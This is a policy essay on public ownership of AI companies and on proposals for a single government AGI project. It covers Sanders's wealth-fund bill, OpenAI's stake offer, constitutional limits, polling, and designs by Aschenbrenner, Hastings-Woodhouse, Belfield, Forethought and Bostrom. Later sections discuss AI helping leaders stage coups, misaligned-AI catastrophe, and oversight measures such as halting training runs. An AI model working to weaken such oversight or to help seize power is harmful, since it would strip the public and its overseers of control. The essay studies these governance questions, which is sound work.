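Shareholders do not normally vote on whether to train or release a model. Managers decide, and the board can overrule them. If public directors held only half the seats, they could block a proposal that needed the board's approval by tying the vote, but they could not stop managers from releasing a model under powers the managers already had. The public directors would need one more vote to change those powers.

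Unlike an ordinary regulator, the commission could use a majority on the board to replace the chief executive, move money from a new model to safety research, or stop a plan before anyone outside the company knew about it. These powers are an advantage where nobody can write the rule in advance.

But the bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. If the commission used its votes to make every company delay the same dangerous capability, a court might find that it had broken this rule. If it delayed only one company, that company's competitors could overtake it. A safety law would apply to all of them at once, so on this point regulation would give the public more control than owning half the shares would.

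### OpenAI, Trump and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's plan "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in economic growth from AI. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of the company (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, The Irish Times, 2026). Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent as well (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

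Altman has presented public shares as a way to spread the gains from AI, not to control it. A 5 per cent holding would suit that purpose, because the government could block almost nothing even with full voting rights. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

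President Trump's proposal is the least definite. In June he spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public, which would become "a partner". Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported putting the shares in a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them towards Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. Bessent's plan would presumably give families money but no influence over the companies, whereas Lutnick's fund could have influence, depending on who voted its shares.

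Anthropic's position is less clear. Sanders's bill lists the company among supporters of a wealth fund and quotes it on using one to "shape the sector's behavior". But in an essay published a week before the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for income support through taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments. As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The bill's list of supporters is loose. It also includes Elon Musk, who had proposed that the government send people cheques, which would not require it to own shares.

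None of the three proposals had produced a public shareholding by early December 2026. Trump was still saying in September that he "might" take stakes, and Roll Call had judged that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Some Americans gained a stake through public pension funds instead. Before Anthropic listed on the stock market, Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that several of these funds stood to profit from its shares. The company listed on 19 November and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. At that price, 5 per cent of Anthropic was worth nearly $88 billion and half was worth $875 billion.

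### How much money the public would receive

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, minus running costs. Before those costs, that is at most $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million Americans. If the same companies gave 5 per cent of their shares instead, the fund would be worth about $700 billion, and the same payout rate would give each person about $100.

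These payments are uncertain. The commission could not be forced to sell shares to fund them, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Private investors would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion in total to pay the public $350 billion. Sanders accepts that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

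Congress would also have to approve the spending each year and could pay for health care or housing instead of sending cheques. The amount available would vary with share prices. Alaska pays its residents an annual dividend from a fund built on oil money, and according to the bill, the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. Sanders's office says that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would still receive less if prices fell.

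A tax on profits could raise similar sums without the government owning shares. American companies pay a federal tax of 21 per cent on their profits, which leaves shareholders $79 of every $100. An owner of 5 per cent of the shares has a claim on just under $4 of that. Raising the tax rate on AI companies by about four percentage points would give the government roughly the same claim. The main advantage of shares is that they gain value before the company makes any profit, as Intel's did after the government took its stake.

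### The argument for public ownership

Sanders's case rests partly on fairness. AI companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and he argues that the people who produced this material should share in the wealth. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett add that decades of publicly funded research made today's models possible. Khanna (2026) reports in *Who should own AI?* that they also fear a few companies with so much wealth will gain political power.

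These are good reasons to tax the companies or make them pay for the work they use, but they do not explain why the payment should be half of the stock. An author whose books helped to train a model would receive the same $1,000 as everyone else, and the chipmakers and robot makers that the bill also taxes may have used none of this material.

The argument about control is more specific to ownership. Spencer Ackerman, who wants full nationalisation, wrote in October that the public cannot see inside AI laboratories and has to guess whether their warnings are sincere. He reports that a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supported, which would have let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

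Ackerman describes this threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because other laws would still apply to a company that caused a smaller disaster. His stronger point is that a regulator may start with too little power if companies such as Anthropic can help write the laws that limit them. But a Congress that let Anthropic write the safety law would also be unlikely to nationalise the company.

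Khanna thinks the safety argument for public ownership is strongest for the most capable models and much weaker for chips, data centres and applications. He would have the state regulate AI companies instead of owning them. Even for the most capable models, he expects public ownership to make development slower and less inventive. Some supporters of Sanders's bill would count slower development as a benefit.

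The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders give a different reason for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that both companies began by promising to put humanity first and ended up protecting their investors. Their proposal depends on investors losing faith in the companies, which had not happened by November, when investors bought Anthropic's shares in the largest stock market listing on record.

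### Competition, speech and better tools

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) object that a government with shares in AI companies would help them against newer rivals. They point out that commentators once thought Yahoo had won the market for internet search and that MySpace would dominate social networks. A government that had invested in either might have protected it from better competitors.

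This applies better to Trump's negotiated stakes than to Sanders's bill, which would take half of every company above the threshold. The bill raises a different competition problem, because one owner would vote half the shares in all the leading rivals. American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, warns that public directors with identical goals could lead the companies to act alike, even if the commission avoided coordinating them. The institute overstates its case when it calls common ownership generally illegal. The law it cites restricts who can be a director of two competitors, and large investment funds already own shares in many competing companies.

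Critics also worry about free speech and privacy. Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether a government shareholder could influence which opinions a chatbot expresses or gain access to what people tell it. The R Street Institute cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage and comedy. The commission does not own the broadcasters, so the example is as much an argument against a licensing agency with vague powers as against public shareholdings. Both would need clear limits on what officials could demand.

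Cato and R Street both prefer general laws. Cato's Huddleston and DeHaven would begin with existing rules on matters such as fraud, civil rights and cybersecurity, and R Street would add broad taxes to deal with AI's effects. Taxes can replace the income from shares fairly well. Existing law is a weaker substitute for the control that shares give, because it barely covers whether a company may train or release a dangerous model. When officials became alarmed about Fable 5, they had to stretch export law to cover it. A new safety law would deal with that problem better than either public shares or the existing rules Cato prefers.

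### Whether a part-owner would regulate less

*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier, 2026), written with Nathan Sanders, makes the objection from the left. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's shares would double in value too, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible. They would also have reasons to weaken rules, tolerate harm to workers and users, and suppress competition.

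A larger stake creates a larger conflict. Suppose a new safety rule reduced the value of every AI company by 10 per cent. The fund in Sanders's bill would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each person would fall by about $100. With a 5 per cent stake, the payment would fall by only about $10. A profits tax also gives the government an interest in successful companies, but far more voters would notice a smaller cheque than a small fall in tax revenue.

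Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a way to reduce the conflict of interest. A separate fund would hold the shares, so that agencies that regulate or buy AI would not own any. The fund's votes would be limited or suspended, and any public directors would be independent trustees with a narrow financial duty. The companies would get no protection from competition law, safety rules or lawsuits, and no preference in government contracts.

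These safeguards would make it harder for officials to use the shares for political ends. The ban on legal immunity is especially useful because a court can enforce it whether or not the government wants it enforced. But even with trustees, the president, Congress and voters would still gain financially when share prices rose. Studies of public bodies and partly state-owned companies give some reason to expect weaker compliance or enforcement, though none has tested a fund like this one.

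Kalash's safeguards would also remove the power that Sanders wants. Trustees whose only duty is to earn money cannot stop a profitable but dangerous model, and a shareholder without votes cannot block anything. Kalash accepts this and leaves safety to independent regulators and courts. A government that follows this advice needs the same safety law as one that owns no shares, and has to enforce it against companies it has invested in.

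Kalash warns that giving away a few per cent could be cheap "political insurance" for the companies against tougher regulation or a break-up. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Altman's offer does not prove such a motive, but Congress should be more suspicious when a company offers a stake than when it resists giving one.

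Sanders's bill tries to prevent one kind of favour by forbidding the fund to rescue a failing AI company. The ban covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still pay for a rescue from ordinary taxes, and might be tempted to if millions of people depended on the fund's payments.

### A tax or a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. An ordinary tax needs no compensation, since the government would otherwise have to pay back whatever it collected. A court would have to decide whether the Sanders bill was a tax or a taking of property.

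Huddleston and DeHaven report the legal scholar Ilya Somin's argument that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports him. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one season. The court ruled that this was a taking of property, even though the growers kept a right to some of the money if the government sold the raisins.

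Defenders of the bill could reply that the raisin programme was meant to support prices and was not a tax. Sanders's bill would amend the tax code and apply to every company above a threshold. The companies would also hand over newly issued shares, whereas the growers gave up raisins they already owned. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, which would lose value, as they also do under ordinary company taxes.

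Somin's side still seems stronger, because a cash tax leaves the owners in control of what remains, while this one would transfer half the votes as well as half the value. Congress could reduce the legal risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay in shares. But few companies could pay half their value in cash, so a court might think the choice wasn't real.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states according to their populations. Dividing a tax this way would be almost impossible for an industry concentrated in a few states. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity because excises are exempt from this requirement. In 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a tax on doing business as a corporation as an excise, but that tax was 1 per cent of income. A charge of half of a company's shares looks much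 more like a tax on property.

If the government had to pay full compensation, the shares would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year. The public would have paid full value for them, so most of the expected gain would disappear.

A company that voluntarily gave the government a 5 per cent stake would have no such claim. But Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that any deal would be voluntary when the government also controls contracts, permits and competition policy. An Intel shareholder has made a similar complaint in court about the government's stake in that company.

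### Public opinion

A June 2026 survey by the polling company Verasight found that 69 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund. It questioned 1,690 adults, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. With a sample of that size, chance alone would normally move the result by only two or three percentage points.

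The wording of the question probably matters more. In August 2025 Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 people about the US government owning a large part of a private company. Only 23 per cent thought this appropriate, and 56 per cent disapproved. In the same poll, 43 per cent supported the Intel stake and 38 per cent opposed it, but more people wanted the government to sell the shares as soon as possible than to keep them.

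Opinion may also have changed in the ten months between the two surveys, as AI became more powerful and more worrying. But Verasight asked about a fund for the public, which sounds like a benefit, while Napolitan asked about government ownership, which sounds like control. The Verasight result is good evidence that Americans want a share of AI's wealth, but much weaker evidence that they want seven political appointees to choose the companies' directors.

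## Proposals for a single AI project directed by the government

Under Bernie Sanders's bill, the public would own half of each large AI company, but the companies would keep competing. Other proposals would bring the most advanced American AI work into a single government-directed project. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The United States had not set up such a project by early December 2026, so much of the argument about it is conjecture.

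### Why rules might come too late

The best-known case for a state project is "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects AI to take over AI research and improve so fast that it far exceeds human ability within about a year, a period he calls an intelligence explosion. In one of his examples, safety tests on a model are ambiguous and its developers consider delaying the next training run by three months, just as spies report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Nobody could write a rule for that situation in advance, so Aschenbrenner, who compares the task to fighting a war, wants a chain of command that can make such decisions.

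This is the most persuasive form of the argument from residual control. A licensing agency could order the three-month delay as quickly as the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline. But unlike a single project, it could not make rival companies pool their chips and researchers to protect the country's lead during the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opposes nationalisation but accepts part of the argument. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he writes that ordinary rule-making would not keep up with very fast progress, and that much would depend on the judgement of whoever was in charge.

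Aschenbrenner's second premise is that companies cannot keep their work secret. A spy who copies a finished model gets the result of the whole investment. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that competition discourages good security. A company may lose to its rivals if strict precautions slow its research by 10 per cent, although the country would gain if every company accepted the delay. He thinks only the government can vet staff thoroughly, threaten them with prison for leaks and guard data centres like military bases.

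He also objects to letting a chief executive control what could be a decisive weapon. But he doesn't expect literal nationalisation. He thinks that the AI developers, the cloud computing companies and the government will probably form a joint venture through something like defence contracts, and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

### How the forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to become frightened in 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

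His premise about rapid progress has held up best. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind his forecast of AGI by 2027. Around the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the test's hardest tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Mathematical skill does not prove that AI can run its own research, and METR's November reviews of Anthropic did not settle how close the company's models were to doing so.

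He was also right that AI's ability to hack would alarm officials, but they responded by restricting particular models instead of taking over the companies. Although a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, the companies were still competing in late 2026, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. The Pentagon had spent much of the year trying to keep Anthropic's software out of its systems, which is hard to reconcile with a government gathering the best developers into one project.

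The premise about theft is the hardest to check because spies rarely leave public evidence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Aschenbrenner's clearest example is the arrest in early 2024 of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. Theft could explain why the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the American leaders, but so could good engineering or training on the answers of American models. If Chinese developers can get this close without stealing model files, guarding the files would protect a lead of only months.

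Some critics reject the idea that a state project is inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, which mostly private companies developed and supply, with the government as a customer. Nuclear material, which the American state once monopolised, may be the exception. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast helps create the arms race it describes. That is plausible, but nobody has measured his essay's influence on policy.

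### A central project with the power to pause

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could centralise AGI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. In her scenario, the government directly controls a single project that trains the most capable models.

The government would not need to buy the companies. The Defense Production Act might let the president compel them to accept contracts and direct scarce computing power to the project. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, even without a formal ban. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

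Her seven safeguards divide authority inside the project.

| Who | Main powers |
|---|---|
| Any member of the technical staff | Stop a training run at once; a longer halt needs approval from more senior people |
| The president | Order an immediate halt to training |
| A civilian board of technical experts | Approve larger training runs and new uses of a model inside the project; decide whether halted work resumes |
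| Audit team | Check that staff follow the safety rules and that the rules work |
| Risk monitoring team | Estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage |
| Intelligence and planning division | Track rivals' progress; plan for theft, threats of war or a coup from inside the project |

Staff could stop work, as any worker on a Toyota production line can. They would have to report dangerous AI abilities quickly, and could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative.

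The board would review each model before training, after the first and largest stage of training, before staff used it in their own work, and before they gave it access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, but the board would judge only technical safety, not how the country should use AI against its rivals.

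As a further safeguard, a national laboratory would develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI, in case the United States and China both wanted to slow down. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its own research, because if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking to keep up.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, and so that following her rules would delay AGI. A government that started the project to beat China would face great pressure to relax those rules. Her board would also be exposed to political pressure, since one of her models for appointing it is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

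### The newest chips for an allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes drawing companies into a joint project more gradually. The United States would lead the project, joined by allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and companies including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, though he admits it is notorious for delays and overspending.

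The plan has five stages:

1. The members agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it goes on sale.
2. They use the chips to train a frontier model, with careful risk assessments, and give member countries access to it.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they invest more in each new generation.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a set period. Private developers can join, build on its models or train smaller ones.
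5. The partnership shares enough information with adversaries to reassure them that it is not hiding a dangerous project.

No law would stop a company from training a frontier model alone, but by the fourth stage it might be unable to get the chips. The companies would still belong to their shareholders but would no longer control their most important decision. This would be semi-nationalisation without the government owning shares. Belfield thinks it is more likely than a takeover, partly because the government would need the companies' willing cooperation.

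He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy. The national project ranks first on security, and the private one on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he offers them as a contribution to a debate.

Two of Belfield's assumptions look weaker than they did in 2024. He expected the cost of training to outgrow what almost any company could raise, but investors have since put vast sums into Anthropic. He also assumed that progress would keep depending heavily on computing power, and said large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his plan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithms had contributed most to recent progress. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer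 than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Belfield uses for frontier systems. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so control of chips would matter. But a developer that can reach the frontier on older chips has less reason to join.

### Whether competition defeats safety rules

Supporters of a single project have good evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, Anthropic's safety policy let it relax its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk of losing to another American company.

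A binding law could do that too, and American reactors became safer under the same regulator even after utilities sold them to more commercial owners. Reactors change slowly, though, and the regulator had decades of experience with them.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds that competition can improve safety. Rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems, as when Amazon discovered the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

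Merging the American companies would not end the race with China. Forethought says that pooling their chips might increase the American lead, leaving more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own efforts in response, and a single American project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find a pause harder to defend. Forethought guesses that the race would intensify, but nobody has evidence of how China would respond.

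A state project can misjudge its rivals' progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore separate the people who assess China's progress from those who build the AI.

### Whether a state project would keep its secrets

AI companies' security is probably too weak to stop a determined state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and that only the top two would protect against such an attacker.

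The government has also failed to keep secrets. Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. *Situational Awareness* itself mentions the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for better protection than the companies provide, but warns that a national project would also be hard to secure.

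Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, and might attract stronger attacks before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks the government could instead provide or require strong protection at several companies. The example of American defence contractors shows that part of this is possible without state ownership, but not that it could protect several AI developers against China's best spies. No public test has compared the two arrangements.

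Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against foreign states would slow safety research as well as other work. Outside reviewers such as METR might find it harder to get access. Belfield adds that secrecy helped to produce false alarms about Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War.

### Who would check the state

Aschenbrenner trusts the state more than the companies because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that the companies' special safeguards collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

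But AI could also weaken the restraints on the state. Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive could stage a coup without the help of the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president could replace reluctant officials and soldiers with AI too. Bostrom makes a similar point about automated policing, propaganda and military power. How far AI could replace people in these roles is conjecture, but if Aschenbrenner counts this risk for chief executives, he should also count it for presidents.

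This danger is the main reason Forethought thinks, very tentatively, that a single Western project would do more harm than good. Such a project would leave no rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the public would probably get less access to advanced AI. The government could promise to sell access and accept limits on its power but later withdraw those promises, whereas competing companies must sell good products to survive. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and says that a higher estimate could change its conclusion.

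The secrecy of the Manhattan Project supports Forethought's concern. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only after he became president. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more recent evidence for the concern. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and sue because it was a separate company. Researchers inside a single state project could have resigned or complained, but there would have been no separate company to refuse the terms.

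Allies might restrain an American project, since it would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield expects Washington to consult them but make the final decisions itself, so their main power would be to leave. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further by proposing an international project that would have a monopoly on AGI while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The proposal draws on Intelsat, a satellite organisation in which countries' votes depended largely on how much they invested. Forethought published the work in January 2026 but said in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it did not plan to continue this research.

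### Shareholders instead of a state project

Bostrom would keep AI in one or more ordinary companies and open their shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments. Some shares might carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, with the shares that carry more votes reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The host government could still block a product, stop development until a company met safety standards and require staff to be vetted. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

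Bostrom expects rich and powerful investors to defend this arrangement because they would lose money if a government seized the companies. Rival countries could share in the gains by buying shares instead of trying to sabotage the companies. He also considers the arrangement fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. On a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and an American project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The difference is small, and it would not help people with no savings, who would have no votes in the companies.

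A more serious problem is that the investors who would resist a seizure would also lose money from a long safety pause. Foreign governments and pension funds could lobby Washington against such a pause.

The US government would also find some of Bostrom's protections hard to accept. In one version, foreign governments hold digital keys to American data centres. If nine countries had keys and the centres needed signals from at least four to operate, any six could shut them down by withholding theirs. The US government is unlikely to agree to that, given that it cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5.

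Bostrom describes his model as close to the existing system and says he is not strongly convinced of it. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the industry a little closer to his model, although the US government has promised none of the protections he wants.

Bostrom accepts that regulation may be too slow, so he would consider placing officials inside the companies, creating a permanent oversight board or, at the extreme, forming a public-private partnership. Such a partnership would look much like Aschenbrenner's joint venture, except that investors around the world would still own shares and have votes. Forethought suggests keeping several companies but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This licensing would apply earlier than the government's current review, which takes place before a model is released.
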